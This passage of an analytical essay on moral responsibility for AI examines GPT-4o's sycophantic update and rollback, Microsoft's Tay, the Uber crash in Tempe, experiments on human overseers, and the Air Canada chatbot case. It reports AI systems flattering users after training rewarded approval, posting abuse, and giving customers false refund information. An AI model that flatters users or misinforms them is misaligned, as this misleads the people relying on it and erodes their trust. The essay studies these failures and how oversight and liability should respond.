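The behaviour came from the last stage of training, in which OpenAI rewards a model's answers. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

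A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and OpenAI scores each answer as

(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight of users' approval. A candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above one third. If one change to the training raises *w* from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change raises it to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Someone who tested each change separately would have seen no problem. OpenAI's early assessment was similar, in that changes that looked beneficial one at a time may have tipped the balance together. The real case was more complicated, since some of the other changes concerned memory and fresher data.

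Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery. The company released the update anyway, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

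OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained about the model's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025), and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in the context of every conversation, but left the model's weights unchanged. On Monday it began replacing the weights with those of the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

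Users' reactions shaped both systems. Tay apparently learned from people's messages as it received them, but with GPT-4o, OpenAI collected the reactions, decided how much weight to give them, trained a new version and tested it before releasing it.

These steps gave OpenAI several chances to catch the problem, but they didn't make the correction faster. Tay was offline within a day, whereas OpenAI took about five days from the start of the GPT-4o release to finish withdrawing it. One likely reason is that flattery is pleasant, which makes it harder to recognise as a fault than a slur. In the trial with real users, the people rating the model were the same people it flattered.

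### Matthias's argument

Matthias was working at a university computing centre when he wrote his paper, and he had lifts and robot pets in mind. His argument goes as follows:

1. People are responsible for something only if they have control over it, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine works as specified and does harm, the operator is responsible. If it doesn't work as specified, the manufacturer is.
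3. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules by which it acts, in response to surroundings that neither of them can predict.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over what it does next, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. For the third step, Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works. Matthias also thinks that society won't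 give up such machines, so cases in which nobody is responsible will become more common.

Tay fits the third step well, since its makers didn't write the abusive posts and couldn't have predicted them. But the fourth step follows only if people must be able to predict a particular harm to be responsible for it. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but we still blame them because they should have foreseen that it might bite someone.

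Microsoft had foreseen abuse in general, since it built filters. It also had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot XiaoIce had been running in China since 2014, and Santa Clara University's *A tale of two chatbots* cites reports that millions of young people there chatted with it. But XiaoIce's success was weak evidence of how Tay would fare with a different public, especially on a platform where strangers could openly organise against it. It was reasonable to expect Microsoft to foresee organised abuse, even if nobody could have predicted the actual posts.

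Matthias mentions in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but for Tay it is the main one. If companies were excused because their machines learn, they would have a reason to prefer machines that learn in use, and a company can be held responsible for choosing such a machine.

### Whether fixing the weights closes the gap

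The third step of Matthias's argument looks false for a model with fixed weights. GPT-4o didn't change its own rules in operation. OpenAI alone had set its weights and could change them, and the model it tested in April was the same one it then released. OpenAI also had an earlier version to go back to. Nobody could have tested the Thursday version of Tay on Tuesday, because it didn't exist yet. A developer that trains a fixed model and runs it on its own machines has much more control than the maker of a learning lift, so if responsibility depends on control, the developer also has more responsibility.

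However, Matthias had other reasons for thinking that people were losing control, and freezing the weights doesn't remove all of them. One is opacity, which he attributes even to networks whose training has finished. An engineer can read the rules of an older kind of program and correct them one by one, but a neural network's knowledge is spread over its weights, and people can only infer it by testing the network and observing its outputs. One of his examples, a system that looks for cancer cells where no pathologist is available, doesn't seem to depend on learning during use.

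Opacity is less of a problem in a fixed network than in one that keeps changing, because test results remain valid for as long as the fixed network is in use. A developer can therefore be expected to test for the faults it has reason to fear. OpenAI had reason to fear flattery and didn't test for it, while some of its staff noticed that something was off just by talking to the model. Opacity would have been a better excuse if nobody had thought of the fault or if reasonable testing would have missed it.

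Matthias objects that tests yield only statistics, and that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out errors. This standard seems too strict. A drug company may know what share of patients will have a bad reaction without knowing which ones. It is still responsible for deciding that the risk is acceptable and for warning people about it.

A harder problem is that a fixed model receives requests, documents and saved notes that nobody anticipated during testing. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, so the same weights could behave differently for two people. As with the coding agent, one can reasonably count saved notes as part of a system's rules. If they count, a fixed model with notes does change its rules in operation, and Matthias's third step is true of it after all. The developer can limit what the notes do or switch them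 off, but it can't test every set of notes in advance.

Many people were also involved. Users pressed the buttons, engineers added the new signal, testers reported their doubts, and someone decided to launch. Most of them acted fairly reasonably on the information they had, so it is hard to single out one person to blame. It would be just as hard if the model had gone on learning.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems that people call a responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame. The people involved may be unable to understand and explain what they did with a system. Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from public bodies that use one. Finally, the people who build and use systems may be unaware of their duties, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil them. OpenAI published a fairly full explanation within days, and fixed weights probably made that easier because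 there was a definite update to examine. But the missing test for flattery is a failure of the fourth kind, which fixed weights do not prevent.

### Who set the standards

Some philosophers accept that developers can lack control and knowledge when harm occurs but deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility back to the people who decided to hand a task to the machine. They include those who design, limit and approve the system and those who put it to work on site. In one of her examples, a care home uses a robot that helps residents to stand up and adapts to each of them. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders. Arguably nobody was negligent,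 but we can still ask those who delegated the lifting to account for the harm.

Porter treats whether developers are also to blame as a separate question, and her standard is strict. They are to blame if they were negligent, but also if they left moral values out of their risk assessment and the system's purpose didn't justify imposing that risk. This standard gives sensible results. Finding cancer in places without a pathologist can justify quite a few false alarms, but it is harder to justify exposing people on Twitter to abuse for an experiment with an amusing chatbot.

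Kahl, whose division of systems by whether they can revise their standards came up with the historian's assistant, goes further and calls the responsibility gap "largely a misdiagnosis". He represents a system's evaluative structure as a pair

ℰ = (Ω(L), R(L))

where L is the same evaluative function as before, Ω(L) is the source of its standards, and R(L) is the set of conditions under which they may be revised. Responsibility belongs to whoever defines and governs this structure, however cleverly the system behaves within it.

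On Kahl's account, the developer is responsible in both cases. GPT-4o's users supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI decided to count them as a reward and how much weight to give them. OpenAI itself writes that interpreting users' feedback is ultimately its responsibility. Tay's users had more direct influence over what Tay said, but Microsoft decided to let their messages shape it. It therefore makes little difference that only Tay learned while in use. If a firm downloads an open-weights model and retrains it with its own rewards, much of the responsibility should move to that firm.

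Asking who controls the standard is a good way to find out who has to answer for a system, but control alone doesn't make someone blameworthy. Suppose a head teacher gives a prize for perfect attendance, and sick children come to school and infect the others. She controls the standard, so she has to explain it and change it, but whether she is to blame depends on whether she should have foreseen the problem. Foreseeability therefore still matters on Kahl's account, and the case against OpenAI is strong mainly because the company knew about the risk of flattery and had heard its testers' doubts.

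If the developer is responsible only for the model's standards, there is also nobody to vouch for its individual answers. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action, so a machine that can't be responsible for its actions can't be held to account for what it tells people. A user whose business plan GPT-4o had praised couldn't hold the model to account for its praise, and presumably nobody at OpenAI had read the plan. OpenAI can answer for training a model that praises too much, but that doesn't mean it judged this plan to be good.

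Finally, we don't have to find a single culprit. The people who set out to corrupt Tay knew what they were doing and are to blame, but this doesn't reduce Microsoft's responsibility, because there isn't a fixed amount to share out. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, make the same point about cases where there seems to be too little responsibility. They call the idea of a "shortfall" confused because a bad event doesn't create a quantity of responsibility that must go to somebody. Matthias partly agrees, since he accepts that nobody is responsible when a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm. To show that a learning machine leaves a gap, one needs a reason beyond the bad results to think that somebody ought to be to blame.

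### The company as the one that learns

After the withdrawal, OpenAI made changes that GPT-4o couldn't make itself. It restored the old weights, which corrected what the model had learned. It announced that flattery and other behavioural faults could now block a release, which changed its release standard. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early, which changed its method of finding errors. This is higher-order learning by the definition used for the nurse and her textbook, but it counts as the company's learning only if a company can be an agent.

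*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organised groups can be responsible. According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A company can have beliefs in this thin sense if its reports and procedures lead it to act as though something were true.

It might seem that these are just the beliefs of its staff. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have used voting examples to show why they needn't be. Suppose a firm releases an update only if its tests are reliable and users will benefit, and it has three reviewers:

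| | Are the tests reliable? | Will users benefit? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm's three reviewers vote on each condition and the firm then applies its rule, it releases the update, although two of the three would have held it back. The firm's decision follows from its procedure and can't be inferred from what most of its members think should happen. OpenAI's account doesn't show that anything like this happened with GPT-4o, but it does describe a procedure in which good measurements outweighed people's doubts. The company could change that procedure without replacing anyone.

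List holds that a morally responsible agent must also be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, have access to the relevant information, and control what it does. OpenAI plausibly meets these conditions. It writes rules about how its models should behave, hears from testers and users, and can retrain or withdraw a model. GPT-4o had no control over its own training, and whether it could make moral judgements is disputed.

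Bhargava and Velasquez doubt that any of this makes a company itself to blame, because companies consist of people and act through them. The company is excused if the people who brought something about are responsible for it, and even if none of them is responsible, it doesn't follow that the company is. In the voting example, they could point out that people adopted the rule and carried it out. They may well be right about blame, but it is easier to show that the company is answerable. Only the company as a whole could restore the old model, explain what had gone wrong and promise to test for it next time, and it would still owe that explanation if everyone involved had since left.

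OpenAI's announcement was only a promise, so whether it learned from the episode depends on what it did later. The right standard is also hard to find. A quick repair to the system prompt, like the one OpenAI made on Sunday night, could also make a model follow credible sources less, as happened in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, and a company that measured only flattery wouldn't notice this.

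List would extend responsibility to AI systems. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or if someone has accepted liability for it. Insurance or other funds would enable a responsible system to pay compensation. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, object that this leaves out blame, and argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems because blame has useful effects, such as changing future behaviour. Blame can change a fixed model's behaviour only indirectly. Complaints about GPT-4o changed later conversations only because OpenAI acted on them. Complaints might have changed Tay directly, but only as more text for it to learn from, like the abuse.

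The main published objection to List's proposal comes from Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*. He thinks it asks too much to require moral AI, because nobody knows how to build it and medical systems without moral judgement may already save lives. Regulators can monitor such systems and withdraw the dangerous ones. He thinks the alternative is unfair, because it makes someone liable who, by assumption, isn't fully responsible. Members of a company are at least part of it, but nobody is part of an AI system in that way, so there is no obvious person to choose. If we choose the people who have agreed to answer for the developer, we are back to ordinary corporate responsibility and have learned nothing special about AI. Da Silva adds that no-fault insurance could compensate patients without making anyone liable. (What courts and legislators have actually decided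 about liability is a separate subject.)

His charge of unfairness is strongest for the systems he has in mind, which keep adapting after they are sold. The programmers lose contact with such a system, and the hospital that bought it can't follow every change. A developer that runs a fixed model on its own servers keeps control of the weights and can withdraw a bad version within a day or so of deciding to. Making that developer pay for the harm is much less unfair, even if it was careful. His other point, that responsibility for AI turns out to be corporate responsibility, fits GPT-4o and Tay well.

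Matthias has moved in a similar direction. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) looked for criteria by which machines could be responsible in a purely legal sense. In 2023, he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

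## The Uber crash in Tempe and the human overseer

Microsoft and OpenAI corrected their chatbots after the harm was done. A self-driving car needs someone who can correct it before it hits anything, so Uber put a person behind the wheel of each test car to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show playing on her phone.

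Most of what we know about the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it determines their causes but does not assign blame.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that Uber had assigned to objects of that type. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a lane was normally to travel along that lane.

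The sensors worked. They detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The car's records show what the software made of her after that:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
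| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. This matters because it takes two positions to estimate a speed. If someone is at *x*₁ at time *t*₁ and at *x*₂ at time *t*₂, her speed across the road is

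(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Someone who moves 1.2 metres in one second will be 3.6 metres further on after another three, which is most of the width of a lane on that road. With only one position there is no speed to calculate, and the software usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. (The real calculation used more information than this.)

Even when the software kept classifying Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle, it assigned her the goal of moving along her lane, so it predicted that she would travel beside the car and never cross in front of it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software assigned no goal even to pedestrians when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

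At 1.2 seconds the software registered an emergency. The car was then moving at about 19.3 metres per second, and its recorded speeds put it roughly 22.3 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it would have had to slow down at a rate of

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s². Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it might just have stopped in time if the brakes had reached full force at once. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but hard braking would at least have made the impact much less violent.

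Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false detections would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when it began. The car travelled almost 19 metres in that second. The software still couldn't prevent a crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the damage. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

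The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. Both companies thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

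### The finding and the court case

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

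The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's self-driving division contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention, failures it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment.

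Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona. In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 reported that, under the plea agreement, her conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

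### What the car could revise

In less than six seconds, the car changed its classification of Herzberg and its prediction of her path many times, and 1.5 seconds before impact it changed its own route to pass to her right. But each reclassification discarded some of what it had gathered, so the car lost her earlier positions several times in three seconds. The historian's research assistant similarly loses Monday's checks when a new conversation begins.

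The car could not revise the rules behind these estimates. These rules included the goals for each type of object, the erasure of an object's history when it was reclassified, the one-second delay and the limit on braking. They would have stayed the same until an engineer changed them, however many people the car passed who were crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had many chances to learn that people cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its drivers for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians. The company had therefore learned about the danger but had not built it into the car's predictions.

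After the crash, the engineers changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. They removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe, and worked with Volvo so that its emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the engineers fixed these faults, but weaker evidence of how the car would handle situations they had not anticipated.

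Matthias's argument about machines that learn in use does not apply to these rules, because Uber's engineers wrote them and could have changed them before March 2018. Unusually, the company had also assigned a person to make up for the car's mistakes.

### Whether the driver was responsible

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who oversee a drone, sets out two conditions that an overseer must meet to be morally responsible for a bad outcome. She must have caused or contributed to it (the causal condition), and she must have understood the situation well enough, including how she could have prevented the outcome (the epistemic condition).

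Vasquez contributed by failing to act. Failing to act can count as a contribution when the person had a duty to act and acting would probably have made a difference. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time.

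However, Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a crash was imminent, and not because the software had misjudged something harmless. A watchful overseer would have seen Herzberg but, unlike an ordinary driver, would then have had to decide whether the car was about to brake by itself. Some careful people would have waited too long. We therefore can't be sure that an attentive overseer would have saved her life, but one would have had a good chance of doing so. Vasquez gave up that chance, so she meets the causal condition.

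The epistemic condition seems harder to meet, because she didn't know Herzberg was there until the last second. But she didn't know because she wasn't looking, and she knew she was supposed to look. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including on the system's limitations, and prohibited drivers from using phones. She didn't need to know about the one-second delay to understand that the software could fail and that she was there in case it did.

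Vasquez's best excuse is automation complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less closely when it seldom fails. The NTSB cites research that found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. If we start from Beta(1, 1), as in the calculation for the historian's website, and count those trips as 73 successes, the estimated chance of trouble on the next trip is 1 in 75. Unlike the car, Vasquez could learn from experience in a lasting way, and she may have learned that watching made no difference.

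Complacency would be a good excuse for an operator whose mind wandered after twenty minutes on a quiet road, but it is a poor one for playing a television show that had started before the car left Uber's garage. It may explain why playing the show seemed safe to her, but she could have chosen not to. She was therefore to blame, although it is hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always works.

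Complacency matters more for judging Uber. If it is a typical effect of reliable automation, as the NTSB holds, an employer can expect some drivers to become complacent even if nobody can predict which ones. Uber also had direct evidence, because it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though its managers seldom checked the videos.

### The moral crumple zone

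People in Vasquez's position can become what the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The crumple zone of a car is the part that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although she had limited control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. Public attention focused on their errors, although they had been left to handle a failure in the automated system.

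The Tempe case fits this description in several ways. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. Uber relied on her to handle the emergencies its software couldn't. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat to log unusual events. This let it run more cars but left each driver without a second observer. According to Fortune (2019), other companies such as Cruise used two people. Uber's managers also had cameras pointed at their drivers but rarely looked at the recordings. Each of Uber's decisions made it more likely that one person's lapse would be fatal.

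One can reply that Vasquez had accepted a clear duty when she took paid work whose main purpose was to watch the road. The prosecutor argued that she had only one job (Newsday, 2023). That isn't quite accurate, because Uber had also given her the second employee's task of logging events on a tablet. But nothing on the tablet required her attention before the crash, so it isn't unfair to hold her to the duty of watching the road.

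This reply shows that Vasquez deserved blame, but not that Elish's description is wrong. Someone can be at fault even if the attention on her helps other people avoid answering for what they did. The county attorney's conclusion also covered only criminal liability, not the broader question of whether Uber's managers acted wrongly.

The reply is weaker for overseers who do their best. Suppose another driver had been watching the road, seen Herzberg, and braked half a second too late because she expected the car to brake first. Her failure would still have been the last human contribution to the crash, and blaming her would be a clear case of what Elish describes. Someone who accepts a duty can fairly be blamed for failing in it only if a conscientious person could usually have fulfilled it. The evidence on complacency suggests that this was barely true of watching one of Uber's cars alone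 for hours.

### Meaningful human control

Judging Vasquez doesn't settle whether anyone had adequate control of the car. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people thought it was not enough for a soldier to press a button. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven analysed it as two conditions, which they adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility:

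- Tracking: the behaviour of the whole system, including its machines, people and organisation, varies with the human reasons that are relevant in the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

Tracking resembles Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a mechanism respond to reasons, and tracing resembles their requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. Tracking does not require anyone to steer the car from moment to moment. A car that reliably stopped for people would satisfy it even if its passengers were asleep.

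In Tempe, the relevant reason was that a person was in the road. That reason is equally strong wherever she crosses, but the software's predictions depended on how it classified her and whether she was near a crosswalk. The software responded to another human reason, the wish to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, which was sensible because needless hard braking can also cause crashes. But in an emergency, Uber's design gave that wish priority for a full second, during which only the driver could respond to the danger to Herzberg. Vasquez was looking at her phone, so no part of the system responded to it. Tracking therefore failed, and the simulation of the revised software suggests that changing the rules could have prevented that failure.

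Tracing is harder to assess. Vasquez understood her duty and could brake, but she had no influence over the car's rules. The engineers knew about the one-second delay but weren't in the car. The manager in charge of safety was also the head of operations and had no experience of safety management. If tracing requires one person who knew all the important facts and could have acted on them that night, the system did not satisfy it. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the person to be a designer, and the engineers who chose to suppress braking presumably understood what it might do to a pedestrian if the driver wasn't watching. On that reading, the system at least partly satisfied tracing, and some people at Uber should have answered for the design.

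So an overseer can be to blame even when human control is inadequate. But punishing Vasquez didn't make the cars more responsive to people in the road. Uber later made changes that didn't require drivers to be better people than Vasquez. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, kept the cars to low speeds, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

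### Experiments on overseers

Making oversight safer can also reduce the overseer's role. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten videos of a delivery drone in flight. Thirty seconds into each, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, a simulated AI assistant left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked reasonable. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

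People with only one available action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash, which matches the two conditions of responsibility. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The group with one action chose correctly more often and faster than the other groups, whose accuracy didn't differ significantly, so the assistant improved performance only when it left people no real choice.

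The ratings of the drone's developer did not differ between the groups. It is less clear whether the ratings of the AI differed, because the abstract reports no change but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. The ratings also measure what people feel, and someone may feel responsible for a crash she couldn't have prevented, or feel innocent after ignoring an obvious warning. The researchers warn that designers could give overseers useless options to make them feel responsible for whatever happens.

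The same experiment gives some idea of how well people catch a system's errors. In the group with one available action, about 70 people made roughly 700 decisions and rejected the assistant's choice only 22 times. Even if all 22 rejections came in the final round, when the assistant was wrong, more than two thirds of the group accepted a bad recommendation. This doesn't show that they were careless, because the assistant had been right nine times in a row and doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A fairer test would give overseers a safe way to reject the recommendation.

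The drone experiment also didn't test for the problem in Tempe, since a sound told participants when to pay attention and each video lasted only forty seconds. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) summarise studies in which people relied too much on automated systems, and others in which they distrusted algorithms that were more accurate than human forecasters. They conclude that having a person present is not enough, and point to less technical qualities, such as self-control and a willingness to do the job. Vasquez's case supports the point about self-control, but the research on complacency suggests that employers shouldn't depend on it. That matters for lawmakers who require human oversight, and it is a reason to set some limits before a system acts.

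Another approach is to help overseers notice errors without making the decision for them. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine a university employee, Unica, who checks the scores that a program gives to applicants for a PhD. She can't examine every case closely, so they propose a monitor that looks for similar applicants with very different scores. If P is the program and *i* and *i*′ are two applicants, the scores pass the check when

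*d*<sub>Out</sub>(P(*i*), P(*i*′)) ≤ *f*(*d*<sub>In</sub>(*i*, *i*′))

Here *d*<sub>In</sub> measures how different the applicants are, *d*<sub>Out</sub> measures how different their scores are, and *f* gives the largest acceptable difference in scores for applicants that far apart. If *f* allows 5 points for two applicants with almost identical records and the program gives them 80 and 55, the monitor alerts Unica. She then knows where to look and can still decide for herself, which helps her meet both conditions of responsibility. But the monitor doesn't check whether *f* or *d*<sub>In</sub> is fair. If the university treats a degree from a less prestigious institution as a large difference, a large gap in scores between two equally able applicants may fall within the limit, and Unica will get no alert.

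## European law, the Air Canada chatbot and legal liability

Judges and lawmakers can usually decide who pays for an AI system's mistakes without settling the philosophical dispute over whether the system is an agent. Legal liability mostly depends on what a person or company promised, sold or controlled.

### The chatbot that promised a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and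 applied within a week of the first purchase, but got no refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

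Rivers applied the rule on negligent misrepresentation, which is much older than chatbots. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. (The prices he lists for the two tickets add up to ten dollars more than the total he used, so the award seems to be ten dollars too low.)

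Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't need to know whether it was a language model or a set of prepared answers. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed tools.

The decision has little authority, though, because it isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. Rivers also inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the contradictory page, without discussing what tests a careful airline would have run. A court might accept that a company had taken reasonable care with a chatbot that very rarely made mistakes. Rivers's rejection of the separate-entity argument is more secure, because only the airline could correct the error for later customers. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's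 words were misleading and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

### Duties under the AI Act

Moffatt got compensation after the event, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties that companies and public bodies must fulfil before and while they use an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, includes Article 3's definition of an AI system. Such a system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", the definition covers fixed systems as well as systems that keep learning. Floridi and Sanders made adaptability a condition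 of being an agent, but a company can't escape the Act by showing that its system isn't adaptable.

The Act's duties fall on people and organisations. A "provider", usually the developer, develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer", or operator, uses a system under its own authority. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their uses, such as hiring, credit or policing, which Annex III lists. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. This group includes many medical devices.

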